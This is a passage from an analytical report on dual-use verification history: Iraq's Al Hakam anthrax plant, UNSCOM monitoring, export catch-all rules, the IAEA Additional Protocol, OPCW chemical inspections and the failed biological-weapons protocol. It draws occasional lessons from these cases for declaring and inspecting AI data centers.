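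Export controls did stop part of the project. Iraq signed a contract abroad for a 5,000-liter fermenter, but the supplier's government did not grant an export license. Licensing could not have stopped the vaccine line, however, because a license depends on the buyer's intentions at the time of sale, and Iraq had imported the line for a lawful purpose five years before it changed its plans.

Al Hakam made botulinum toxin from early 1989, and in August 1990 it switched its largest fermenters to anthrax. Iraq eventually declared making 13,600 liters of concentrated toxin and 8,425 liters of concentrated anthrax. UNMOVIC calculated that the fermenters could have produced 21,105 to 28,020 liters of toxin and 11,700 liters of anthrax. The difference does not prove that Iraq made more than it declared, because nobody could establish how long the fermenters had stood idle.

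Iraq first declared the site to UNSCOM in May 1991, as a plant being prepared to make vaccines or other microbial products. When inspectors arrived that September, Iraq said the site made only single-cell protein, an animal feed of dried microbes. This cover story was based partly on real work, since another Iraqi site had studied single-cell protein around 1980, and the research reports Iraq gave inspectors dated from 1980 to 1983. Iraq later added fertilizers and a bacterial insecticide to the products it claimed. According to the Middle East Policy Council, the samples it showed inspectors were professionally made.

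Al Hakam's cover story gradually became partly true. By 1995 the factory was making insecticide, and workers had begun building a much larger feed plant. UNMOVIC thought Iraq might have continued the work partly to keep its equipment and skilled staff together. A rule based only on current use would have classed Al Hakam as a civilian plant.

### The evidence about its purpose

The first inspectors noticed unusual features at Al Hakam in 1991 and suspected that the site was the next stage of a weapons program. But a 1994 inspection report, quoted in the chronology CBW Events, concluded that the site could not make biological weapons because it lacked proper containment, the barriers that keep dangerous microbes inside a building.

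That was a bad test, because Iraq had made anthrax there without the containment a careful operator would want. It had ordered a system to filter the air entering and leaving the animal house, but the supplier did not deliver it after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The order was better evidence than the missing filters, because a plant that makes chicken feed has no infectious material to contain. When UNSCOM asked for the ventilation plan of another building, the Iraqis said that page of the drawings was lost.

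Iraq's purchases were the strongest evidence. In autumn 1994 UNSCOM reviewed what it had learned from inspections and from supplier countries' governments, and tried to match Iraq's imports to their declared uses. In 1988 Iraq had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients used to grow bacteria, supposedly for diagnostic tests in hospitals. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. At that rate the media would have lasted about 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five.

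Other details of the purchase also did not fit hospital use. Growth media spoils quickly once a package is open, so laboratories buy it in packs of up to 1 kg, but Iraq's came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. The order did not include the types hospitals used most. UNSCOM could account for only 22 tonnes. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 tonnes to hospitals, where rioters destroyed the media in 1991, and that it had sent none to regions without riots. It supported this account with documents it later admitted having "recreated".

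A regulator could apply the method to AI data centers by comparing the chips and electricity a company buys with the work it declares. The regulator would need to know how much the declared work normally uses. That is fairly easy to estimate for hospital tests but harder for AI research, in which one project can need thousands of times as much computing as another.

Al Hakam's layout and paperwork also suggested that it was not the civilian feed plant Iraq claimed. Its three separate areas were spread over a site of 3 by 6 km, and no foreign contractor had ever visited. Iraq could produce no public announcement of the plant, which it said was meant to be one of the world's largest of its kind. It had also falsified a certificate for one fermenter, naming another site and another organization as the user. The business plan was weak too, since the planned feed plant would have made about 500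 tonnes a year and an Iraqi official put the country's needs at 200,000 tonnes or more.

Laboratory tests were less conclusive. UNSCOM sampled the insecticide in mid-1995 and found that nearly all the bacteria lacked the gene for the insect-killing protein, so the product seemed useless as an insecticide. UNMOVIC later suggested that the strain might have lost the gene during production. Most of the dried powder was fine enough for people to inhale, but UNMOVIC thought this was more likely due to the clay mixed into it.

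In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council that there was a high risk that Iraq had bought the materials for biological weapons and used some of those materials. On July 1 Iraq admitted making anthrax and botulinum toxin at Al Hakam, but denied putting either into weapons. On August 7 Hussein Kamel, the general who had overseen the weapons programs, left for Jordan. Ten days later Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, and on August 20 UNSCOM obtained a large cache of documents. The United Nations' October 1995 *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* describes these events.

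The inspectors therefore had a strong circumstantial case before anyone confessed. Their evidence showed that Iraq's explanation was false, but they needed the admissions and documents to establish what Al Hakam had made, how much, and for which weapons. UNSCOM supervised the factory's demolition in May and June 1996.

### Monitoring breweries and universities

Destroying Al Hakam still left Iraq with many ordinary sites that could do similar work, so UNSCOM monitored dual-use equipment and activities wherever they were.

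Monitoring began with a baseline inspection, in which a team recorded a site's buildings, equipment and normal activities so that later inspectors could recognize changes. Inspectors put tamper-evident tags on important equipment. Iraq had to give notice before moving that equipment and update its declarations every six months. Teams based in Baghdad made visits, often without warning, and aircraft photographed the sites. By April 1995 the Baghdad center could view footage from 107 remote-controlled cameras.

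In October 1995 UNSCOM was monitoring 79 biological sites, only five of which were known to have played a significant part in the weapons program. Another 35 were research institutes and universities, and 13 were breweries, distilleries and dairies. To keep the monitoring manageable, UNSCOM sorted the sites into four classes, with nine under the most intense monitoring and 45 under the least. By January 1999 it listed more than 250 biological sites and 1,334 tagged items, according to its own assessment in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999). The resident biological team had eight to ten experts, or one for every 25 to 30 sites.

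The Security Council approved a separate system for checking imports in 1996. Iraq and the exporting governments both had to report shipments of listed dual-use goods, and inspectors checked the goods on arrival. UNSCOM had expected at most 2,000 shipments in a normal year. At first, governments did not always know what to report, because some descriptions on the list were unclear and some items appeared on no other control list.

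Monitoring worked best for missiles. UNSCOM was confident that it could follow declared design, production and testing, and detect changes to declared missiles. Cameras were useful at engine test stands, where they could record both declared and undeclared firings.

Cameras helped much less in biology, because a fermenter growing anthrax can look much like one growing a harmless relative. UNSCOM called them a secondary tool that could not settle whether forbidden work was under way. Inspectors relied instead on visits, interviews and records, and some key sites had to send monthly figures on staff, water, electricity, laboratory animals, and materials received and produced. Inspectors could use a sudden rise in several of these figures to decide where to go next, although it would not identify the product. UNSCOM also planned to check declared output with sensors that would log how often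 a process ran and for how long.

Some work was too small for these controls to catch. Iraq said it had made 2,200 liters of aflatoxin, a mold toxin, in small glass jars. Years into the monitoring, the biological team was still finding equipment, materials and whole sites that Iraq should have declared. In early 1996, missile inspectors found a pilot plant for a rocket propellant ingredient by visiting a site that was not on their list. UNSCOM concluded that biological monitoring could at best deter misuse at the sites it inspected.

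The Special Commission (UNSCOM) and Iraq also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had forbidden items or declare that it had complied. UNSCOM refused, because the resolutions required Iraq to disclose everything and the inspectors only to verify it. The inspectors left that December. The 1999 expert panel accepted that complete verification might be impossible when the objects are easy to hide, and called the amount of uncertainty to tolerate "a policy judgement".

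Iraq also had a legitimate worry about secrecy. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence services had secretly rigged UNSCOM equipment to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* recounts. The UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors where possible, instead of experts on loan from governments.

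### The nuclear dual-use list of 1992

Exporting countries also changed their rules. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed on a list of dual-use goods, including precision machine tools, high-strength materials and flow-forming machines, with technical limits that excluded less capable items. A flow-forming machine, for example, was listed if it had at least three rollers and could be equipped with computer control.

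Under the list, governments had to license these sales, and to refuse if the item was for a nuclear explosive or for fuel work outside safeguards, or if the risk of diversion was unacceptable. Inspectors did not have to follow the goods. Officials were to consider whether the equipment suited its stated use and whether that use suited the buyer. Similar checks would have exposed the order for 39 tonnes of hospital media, although this list did not cover biology.

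### Controls on anything at all

A list of controlled goods can't include every useful item, and a buyer can order a machine just below the list's limits. In December 1990 the United States announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which extended the catch-all approach already used for nuclear work to missiles and chemical and biological weapons. Under the resulting rules, an ordinary pump or valve could need a license because of its destination.

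Either what the exporter "knows" or what the Commerce Department tells it can trigger the requirement. If officials see an unacceptable risk, the department may inform the exporter by private letter or public notice, without having to show that the exporter knew anything beforehand.

Under the Export Administration Regulations, knowledge includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will come about. Officials may infer this awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning them. An exporter who tells the sales staff not to ask what a customer makes can therefore be legally treated as knowing it.

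Under the European Union's first dual-use regulation, which took effect in 1995, an exporter needed a license for an unlisted item if national authorities said that it was or might be intended for weapons of mass destruction or missiles to carry them. An exporter who was aware of such a use had to tell the authorities, who then decided whether to require a license. Member states could extend this duty to exporters who had grounds to suspect such a use, and Britain did.

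Exporters complained that these rules made them responsible for judging foreign customers without the help of an intelligence service. American firms also feared that they would lose sales to competitors in countries without a similar rule and that the buyers would still get the goods.

The Commerce Department answered the first complaint with guidance on warning signs, or "red flags". They include a buyer who turns down routine installation or training, and a product that does not fit the buyer's business, such as a sophisticated computer for a small bakery. An exporter generally has no duty to investigate the customer's statements unless it sees such signs, in which case it must ask questions and may have to hold the sale or apply for a license. The complaint about competitors weakened somewhat as Europe and others adopted catch-all rules, though the consistency of those rules depended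 on how each government enforced them.

The bakery example shows how the knowledge test would have applied to Al Hakam's suppliers. A seller with an order for tonnes of hospital media in industrial drums would have had reason to ask questions. The seller of the fermenter with the false certificate might not have, and only a warning from a government with better information could have stopped that sale. Later American export rules for AI chips use the same two tests, the seller's knowledge and a government warning.

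### The Additional Protocol of 1997

Catch-all controls help keep goods out of a secret program, but they do not detect a program that already exists. In May 1997 the IAEA's Board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that adds to a state's ordinary safeguards and gives inspectors more means of judging whether the state's nuclear declaration is complete.

The Additional Protocol keeps the old definition of a facility but extends oversight beyond facilities. States that accept the protocol must report many things that involve no nuclear material, including government-backed research on the fuel cycle, factories that make centrifuge parts, and exports of specialized nuclear equipment. They must also report uranium mines and plants that concentrate uranium ore. On nuclear sites, they must describe every building and its purpose, which would have covered the neighboring buildings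 at Tuwaitha.

Inspectors can ask for access with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can go anywhere on a nuclear site to check for undeclared material or activities. At most other declared locations, they need a question or an inconsistency to resolve, and they normally have to give the state a chance to explain it first. States may use managed access to protect commercial secrets and information that would help someone make a weapon.

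The protocol also gives inspectors wider rights to take environmental samples. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory looks for particles of uranium or plutonium far too small to see. The mix of isotopes in a uranium particle reveals how far it has been enriched, so a few particles can contradict a declaration. In August 2003, before Iran signed the protocol, the IAEA sampled a workshop in Tehran that the Iranians had extensively renovated, and still found highly enriched uranium. Iran blamed second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad, an explanation the IAEA later found broadly consistent with its evidence. The samples proved that enriched uranium had been there but did not prove that Iran had enriched it. Computing leaves no comparable physical residue, so an inspector at a data center would depend on records that someone had chosen to keep.

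The protocol is voluntary, and Iran applied it only from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021. It also does not let inspectors search anywhere they like. If a state cannot give the IAEA access to an undeclared location for sampling, it need only make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means, such as access to a place nearby. States must report research on steps such as enrichment and reprocessing, but a laboratory that only designs the explosive parts of a bomb, and handles no nuclear material, can still fall outside the declaration.

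## The chemical treaty defines weapons by purpose (1993 to today)

Iraq's growth media was a legal product, but Iraq had bought far more than its hospitals could use. Two treaties make this comparison between quantity and peaceful need part of the definition of a weapon. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993, applies a similar rule to chemicals. It also provides for inspections, which negotiators later tried and failed to add to the biological treaty.

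### Purpose, type and quantity

The chemical treaty took effect in April 1997, and its members set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to check that they comply. Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on living processes can kill people or animals, disable them temporarily or harm them permanently. Under a rule known as the general-purpose criterion, toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them count as chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for permitted purposes and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

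The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, policing and protection against toxic chemicals. Armed forces may also use toxic chemicals for purposes that don't depend on their toxicity, such as rocket fuel.

The OPCW's 2000 fact sheet *What Is A Chemical Weapon?* explains why the definition has to be so broad. Chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide were weapons in the First World War and are now ingredients in many commercial products. A simple list of banned chemicals would either include them, at great cost to industry, or leave them out.

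A criterion based on purpose also covers chemicals that nobody thought to list. In February 2026 five European governments announced that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog and absent from the treaty's lists. Chemists have made it in laboratories since the 1990s in search of a new painkiller, but they gave up on that use because the risk of overdose was too high. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the Director-General wrote that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory.

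The quantity clause matters because an innocent intention is easy to state and hard to disprove. Suppose a waterworks uses 2 tonnes of chlorine a week to disinfect drinking water. A stock of 10 tonnes would last five weeks and needs no explanation. A stock of 1,000 tonnes would last nearly ten years, and the manager could not justify it just by saying that it was for drinking water. The clause on types covers chemicals that the stated purpose doesn't require in any amount, since a waterworks has no use for even a gram of the nerve agent sarin. Excessive stocks get harder to identify as a country's legitimate chemical industry grows, because its government has an ordinary reason to hold more chemicals.

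If nobody inspects stocks of a chemical that has both permitted and forbidden uses, officials may learn of a forbidden purpose only after someone has acted on it. The treaty lets police use tear gas but bans its use as a method of warfare. By the end of 2024, 137 members had declared holding riot control agents, mainly tear gases (OPCW, 2025). The OPCW does not routinely inspect these stocks. Its head acknowledged in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) that it therefore cannot verify that governments use them only for policing. Its evidence of battlefield use in Ukraine was the tear gas CS, which laboratories found in grenades and soil that Ukrainian investigators had collected at the front.

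### What counts as a production facility

Members must destroy every chemical weapons production facility or convert it to permitted work, so the treaty defines these facilities more narrowly than the weapons. The definition covers equipment "designed, constructed or used" at any time since January 1, 1946, to fill chemical weapons or to carry out the final stage of making certain chemicals, along with the building that houses it. Those chemicals are the ones on Schedule 1, the treaty's list of known warfare agents and their closest ingredients, and any other chemical that could be used as a weapon and for which the country has no permitted use above 1 tonne a year. The second category prevents a government from escaping the definition by developing a new nerve agent that is not on the list.

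The treaty excludes three kinds of plant from its definition of a production facility. The first is a plant with the capacity to make less than 1 tonne of the chemical a year. Capacity means the most the plant has produced in test runs under the best conditions or, if there is no such figure, the output its designers calculated, so an owner cannot get below the limit by running the plant slowly. The second is a plant where the chemical is an unavoidable by-product and no more than 3 percent of total output, provided that the site is subject to declaration and inspection. The third is the one small declared facility that each member may have to make Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes.

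The table applies these rules to an imaginary plant that makes 3,000 tonnes of insecticide a year.

| What happens at the plant | Does it hold chemical weapons? | Is it a production facility? |
|---|---|---|
| It sells all its insecticide to farmers | No | No |
| It made 5 tonnes of sarin for the army in 1985 and has made only insecticide since | No, if no sarin remains | Yes |
| The owner installs a line for 50 tonnes of sarin a year but never starts it | No, if there are no ingredients for it | Yes |
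| A Schedule 1 chemical forms as an unavoidable 2 percent of output | No, if the owner disposes of it | No, if the site is open to declaration and inspection |
| A back room with a capacity of 0.5 tonnes a year makes sarin for the army | Yes | No |
| Workers load the insecticide into shells for use against people | Yes | Yes |

Under the treaty, an ordinary insecticide line is not a chemical weapons production facility just because engineers could adapt it to make a nerve agent. The definition does cover past use, so a chemical plant with a history like Al Hakam's would stay under control after its owner switched to insecticide.

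The by-product limit is less strict than it looks, because three percent of 3,000 tonnes is 90 tonnes, which would be a large arsenal. It therefore makes sense that the exclusion applies only to sites that inspectors can visit. The treaty needs both definitions to cover cases like the back room, which is too small to be a production facility. The sarin in it is still a weapon, and the government that ordered it has broken the treaty.

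Fourteen members have declared 97 production facilities. They destroyed 74 and converted the other 23, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). Inspectors still return to some converted plants, including two in Libya in 2024.

Similar wording would keep an AI data center regulated after a change of tenant like the one at Colossus 1. The case for this is weaker than in chemistry, because the new tenant would get the machines but not the old tenant's models.

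### Lists and thresholds for inspectors

The OPCW could not inspect every place that holds a toxic chemical, so for its routine work it relies on three lists, called schedules, and a fourth category for other large chemical plants. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses, but industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, are ordinary industrial products that can also be used as weapons or to make them. Chlorine is on none of the lists, although anyone who uses it to poison people is using a chemical weapon.

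The fourth category, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make discrete organic chemicals, which are all carbon compounds except carbon's oxides, its sulfides and metal carbonates. The British Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) gives the thresholds as more than 200 tonnes of these chemicals a year, or more than 30 tonnes of any one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements found in many warfare agents. Exceeding the lower threshold triggers a declaration, but inspections begin only above 200 tonnes, according to the UK National Authority's guide for businesses, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

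| Category | Inspections apply above | Minimum notice | Longest visit | Sites open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2024 | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any declared production | 24 hours | No limit | 28 | 11 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours | 229 | 42 | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours | 374 | 10 | 10 |
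| Other | 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours | 4,441 | 137 | 130 |

Nearly nine in ten of the sites open to inspection are in the fourth category. The OPCW covers them because of what they could make, so this category is the closest thing in the treaty to a rule for general-purpose computers. But annual output is a rough guide to capability. A plant that makes 50,000 tonnes of one solvent in purpose-built pipes is covered, while a drug maker that produces 150 tonnes a year of many compounds, and changes its equipment for each, may not be. The OPCW's head warned in November 2025 that new technology had made dangerous synthetic opioids such as fentanyl faster, easier and cheaper to produce, and that this threatened the verification system.

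### How often inspectors come

Inspectors visit some of the four categories of site far more often than others. At the 2025 rate, a Schedule 2 site could expect a visit about once every five years, and a site in the fourth category about once every 34 years.

The OPCW selects sites with an algorithm that, according to the British guide, takes account of the risk a site seems to pose and when inspectors last came. The choice is partly random for Schedule 3 sites and sites in the fourth category. Many sites fall into more than one category. The imaginary insecticide plant would belong to the fourth, and also to Schedule 2 if it used more than 10 tonnes a year of certain ingredients. When the OPCW makes its random selection for one category, it takes account of visits made under another, so that inspectors don't keep returning to the same mixed sites.

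From 1997 to August 2025, inspectors made 4,891 industry visits in more than 80 countries. They made 241 a year from 2015 to 2019, but only 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic. The number had recovered to 200 by 2024. The OPCW plans 210 visits for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but its head warned in March 2026 that travel costs and poor security in several countries might prevent inspectors from completing the 2026 plan.

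The 200 visits of 2024 took 2,223 inspector-days, about 11 per visit. If a similar body spent the same total time on the 86 large AI sites in Epoch AI's estimate, each site would receive about 26 inspector-days a year. Staffing would therefore not rule out frequent visits to the largest data centers, although inspectors there would need different skills.

### A day at the plant

Most of these visits are short. Two to four inspectors normally visit a plant in the fourth category, and they have 24 hours for their work and up to another 24 to write their report. In Britain, officials meet them at the airport, check their equipment against an approved list and stay with them throughout.

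The inspectors arrive knowing little about the plant, because the declaration does not describe its manufacturing processes. Managers brief them for about an hour, and the inspectors then agree on a plan for the visit. They inspect the production areas and control rooms, and can also ask to see disused plants, waste treatment, warehouses, first-aid rooms and the fire station. Unusual air filters or medicines could show that the staff are protecting themselves from something more toxic than the declared product.

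Inspectors do not operate the equipment. If they want a sample, the company's staff take it while the inspectors watch. Sampling is rare. Only six of the industry visits in 2024 included it.

Inspectors then check the declaration against production logs, invoices, delivery notes and stock counts. At sites with scheduled chemicals, they also calculate a mass balance, much like the accounts nuclear inspectors keep. Suppose the insecticide plant began the year with 20 tonnes of a Schedule 2 ingredient, bought 320 tonnes, sent 5 to waste and had 25 left, so it must have used 310. If each tonne of insecticide needs 100 kg of the ingredient, the year's output accounts for only 300 tonnes, and the inspectors would ask about the other 10. The gap could come from a slightly wasteful production run or an undeclared batch of something else.

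The figures come mostly from the company's own books, so an owner who falsified purchases, production and sales consistently might pass inspection. That takes more effort than a single lie, because customers, suppliers and customs offices have records too. At sites in the fourth category, inspectors check only how much the plant produced in the previous calendar year.

### What the inspections have found

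Inspectors grade discrepancies at three levels. The lowest, a recommendation to gather further information, covers small errors such as an outdated company address. An "issue requiring further attention" is more serious and may involve undeclared work with scheduled chemicals. An "uncertainty" means that inspectors could not rule out that someone had diverted scheduled chemicals or secretly made Schedule 1 chemicals. Missing records or refusing access is enough for an uncertainty, and in Britain the company could face prosecution for either.

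In 2024 the inspectors recorded no uncertainties. They raised issues requiring further attention at 11 of the 200 inspections and recommended further information at 108. Three other sites turned out not to be open to inspection because of mistakes in their declarations. The OPCW gives these totals but does not say what the issues were.

These results are reassuring about declared plants, but they also show that many declarations contain errors, even though companies have been filing them for more than 25 years. Trade reports match even less well. For 2023, members declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the reporting threshold, and 567 of them, about 70 percent, had discrepancies. Many of these may come from ordinary differences in dates or product descriptions, but a diverted shipment would be hard to notice while most of the figures disagree.

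Some governments also file late. By the March 31, 2026 deadline, 72 members had submitted declarations for 2025, including six that had nothing to declare, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). For 2024, 76 members met the deadline and 25 more filed during the following year. Kuwait filed its 2024 declaration one day before the 2025 declaration was due.

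Syria shows what routine checks of declared sites can miss. It joined the treaty in 2013 and declared a chemical arsenal, and by January 2016 the OPCW had verified that the declared arsenal was destroyed. But inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration, and Syria amended it 20 times, adding a production facility, four research sites and six warfare agents. The OPCW has raised 26 issues since 2014 and considers seven of them resolved.

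After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, inspectors could work much more freely in Syria. They now think more than 100 locations may have been involved in the program. In January 2026 they went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders that might have been chemical weapons. Syrian officials told them that the cylinders had left the base in December and that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. In June 2026 the new authorities added more facilities, munitions and storage sites to Syria's declaration, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group.

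The inspectors had reported for years that the declaration was incomplete, but they could not find what was missing until a different government let them look.

### Managed access

Inspectors who walk through a factory can learn trade secrets, so companies may use managed access to limit what they see. A company can cover equipment and remove office papers unrelated to the inspection, log off computers, and limit how many inspectors enter a sensitive area. In random selective access, inspectors choose a few of the buildings, filing cabinets or documents, and the company shows them only those.

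Random selection is much better at detecting a large operation than a single hidden laboratory. If a site has 50 similar rooms and only one contains evidence, inspectors who choose five rooms have a 10 percent chance of picking it. If ten rooms contain evidence, they have a 69 percent chance of picking at least one.

A company that uses managed access must still show that it complies. The British guide advises companies to use managed access sparingly, because routine use would make inspectors suspicious and lead to more questions. If a company hides too much, the inspectors may also have to record an uncertainty.

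### The inspection nobody has requested

For undeclared sites, the treaty provides challenge inspections. Any member that suspects another of a violation can ask the OPCW to inspect any place on the suspected member's territory. The accused government gets 12 hours' notice, and a large team may then work at the site around the clock for up to 84 hours. The government has no right to refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council, 31 of its 41 members, can stop the inspection.

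By October 2025 no government had requested a challenge inspection, although the OPCW still holds exercises to prepare for one. An accuser might have to reveal how it learned of the site, would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and might invite a challenge in return. Governments have preferred milder procedures. In 2025, for example, Benin, Chad and Mauritania asked Sudan to clarify allegations of chemical weapons use in its civil war, and the two sides began a dialogue under the Executive Council. The OPCW has no authority to open a case of this kind on its own initiative.

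### Al-Shifa

The United States had acted on an earlier accusation against Sudan without an inspection. On August 20, 1998, two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory near Khartoum. Sudan did not join the chemical treaty until 1999, so a challenge inspection was not possible.

The main physical evidence was a soil sample that an agent working for the CIA had collected near the factory. American officials said that it contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX, and that EMPTA had no commercial use. They also pointed to financial links between Sudan's military industry and Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, and to contacts between Sudanese and Iraqi weapons experts.

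Several of the claims weakened within weeks. Officials had said the factory did not sell medicines, but it made them for people and animals and had a contract, approved under a United Nations program, to supply veterinary drugs to Iraq. Chemists pointed out that researchers had studied commercial uses for EMPTA, although nobody was known to sell products made with it. Officials learned only after the strike that a businessman named Salah Idris had bought the factory about five months earlier. The United States froze his bank accounts and released them in 1999 after he sued. Sudan asked the UN Security Council to send investigators, but none went. Clinton administration officials continued to defend the strike.

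Under the general-purpose criterion, the sample was evidence of the type of chemical but not the quantity. It also could not show whether the factory had made the EMPTA, stored it or had nothing to do with it. Outsiders could not test the sample either. In Ukraine, by contrast, the OPCW checked who had handled each sample since its collection and had two laboratories analyze it independently.

EMPTA belongs to a group of phosphorus compounds on Schedule 2. In November 2018, OPCW inspectors found a chemical from the same group at a Syrian research center. They asked the government to explain it and returned for further inspections, but six years later they still did not have a sufficient explanation to close the issue.

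## Biological negotiators fail to agree which sites to declare (1994–2001)

When Iraq built Al Hakam, the treaty banning biological weapons had no inspectors. In September 1994 the treaty's members created the Ad Hoc Group to draft a protocol that would add checks. The group's mandate called for measures that would apply to "all relevant facilities and activities" and intrude as little as possible (quoted in Dando and Whitby 2025). From 1995 the negotiators met in Geneva several times a year, and much of their work was deciding which facilities were relevant.

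Equipment was a poor guide to which sites to declare, because breweries have fermenters, and food and drug companies own freeze-dryers, which turn a wet culture into a powder that keeps. Quantity was little better, because microbes multiply. With enough nutrients, bacteria that double every 30 minutes grow from one gram to about a tonne in ten hours. Real cultures run short of nutrients, but a weapons program can still keep a tiny stock and grow the rest when needed.

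A 1999 draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group left even the definition of "facility" unsettled. It gave two versions in brackets, which negotiators used to mark wording they had not agreed on. One covered rooms and buildings that "are used" for certain biological activities, and the other covered those that "can be" used for them. Under the second version, almost any university biology department could have been a facility.

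### Counting the sites

The negotiators used "trigger" to mean a feature of a site that would oblige a government to declare it. Pearson (1997) argued in *Discriminating Triggers for Mandatory Declarations* that triggers should pick out tens of sites in each country, because if they picked out hundreds, governments would miss some and nobody would trust the result. Several governments tested possible triggers by sending questionnaires to their own laboratories and factories. The table shows how many sites each trigger would have covered on its own.

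| Trigger | Canada | Britain | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work with microbes or toxins on a danger list | About 750 | 90 | 44 |
| Genetic engineering | 600 to 700 | 170 | 21 |
| Growing microbes for production | 30 | Over 170 | 55 |
| Military biology or biodefense | 20 | Not reported | 1 |

Most single triggers covered too many harmless sites, but combinations of triggers covered far fewer. Of the 44 Italian sites that worked with listed agents, only 17 could also produce microbes. The Netherlands found six sites that met both criteria. With a mixture of single and combined triggers, Canada expected to declare 30 to 50 sites and Italy 40.

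The counts are also inconsistent. Britain has about twice as many people as Canada, but it reported far fewer sites that worked with listed agents and far more that grew microbes. The two questionnaires probably defined these activities differently, and a treaty would have needed one definition of each for every country.

Pearson acknowledged that the surveys came only from developed countries, and he urged Russia, the United States and developing countries to run their own. He also left one group of plants for further study. These plants handled no listed agent but had sealed equipment and could switch to making weapons agents quite quickly.

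Combined triggers could also reduce the number of AI data centers that must be declared, since few sites with accelerators train the largest models. But the second half of such a trigger is an activity, which a regulator has to learn about from the operator or from separate evidence.

### The triggers of 2001

By early 2001, delegations had agreed on declaring the most secure laboratories and sites that worked with listed agents, but not on several other kinds of site, according to the Arms Control Association's *Tóth Issues Draft BWC Protocol, Reactions in Geneva Mixed*. On March 30, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, who chaired the talks, released a 210-page draft with a compromise on every open question.

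Some of the draft's triggers depended on a laboratory's level of containment. Maximum-containment laboratories handle the deadliest viruses, such as Ebola, and high-containment laboratories handle germs such as tuberculosis. The table draws on two summaries of the draft, Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text* and Pearson, Dando and Sims's *The Composite Protocol Text* (2001).

| Trigger | What it would cover | What it would miss |
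|---|---|---|
| Biodefense | A summary of each national program, with details of the larger laboratories | Details of smaller defense laboratories |
| Maximum containment | Every such laboratory | Weapons work done with fewer precautions |
| High containment | Laboratories over 100 square meters that made vaccines or certain other products, or genetically modified a listed agent | Smaller laboratories, and those that only studied or diagnosed disease |
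| Listed agents | Sites that combined a listed agent with certain kinds of production, genetic engineering or aerosol work | New or unlisted agents, and stocks that nobody was working on |
| Production | Makers of vaccines, microbes and biological pest controls, in specified circumstances | Full coverage of drug and antibiotic plants, some of which owed only general information |

The triggers overlapped, which closed some of the gaps. A 90-square-meter laboratory that produced anthrax would not have met the containment trigger, but it would have met the one for listed agents. The second trigger would have worked only if the government disclosed the anthrax.

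Al Hakam shows how much depended on that admission. Its containment was too poor for the containment triggers to apply, and Iraq was hiding its work with anthrax. The British survey counted 62 sites in a category for plants making products such as microbial animal feed and biological insecticides, the two products in Iraq's cover story. Under Tóth's draft, such a plant might have had to provide only general information, and it would not have received random visits until members had reviewed the rule.

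### Visits and rehearsals

The draft would have created an organization of about 250 people that could make at most 120 visits a year, including 60 to 90 to randomly chosen declared sites. Pearson, Dando and Sims assumed in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001) that governments would declare 2,500 sites worldwide. Even at 90 random visits a year, each site would then receive one about every 28 years on average, which is close to the current rate for ordinary chemical plants.

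The host would get 14 days' notice of a random visit by up to four people. The visitors could normally bring only instant cameras, voice recorders, protective equipment and computers. The host would operate the cameras and decide how much of the site to show. The visitors would check whether the declaration matched the site, and the draft did not ask them to search for weapons.

A government that suspected a violation could request an investigation, with up to 25 people at the site for 84 hours. But a facility investigation could begin only if a majority of a 51-member council voted for it, whereas a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. The government under investigation would also make the final decision on access and could refuse to allow samples.

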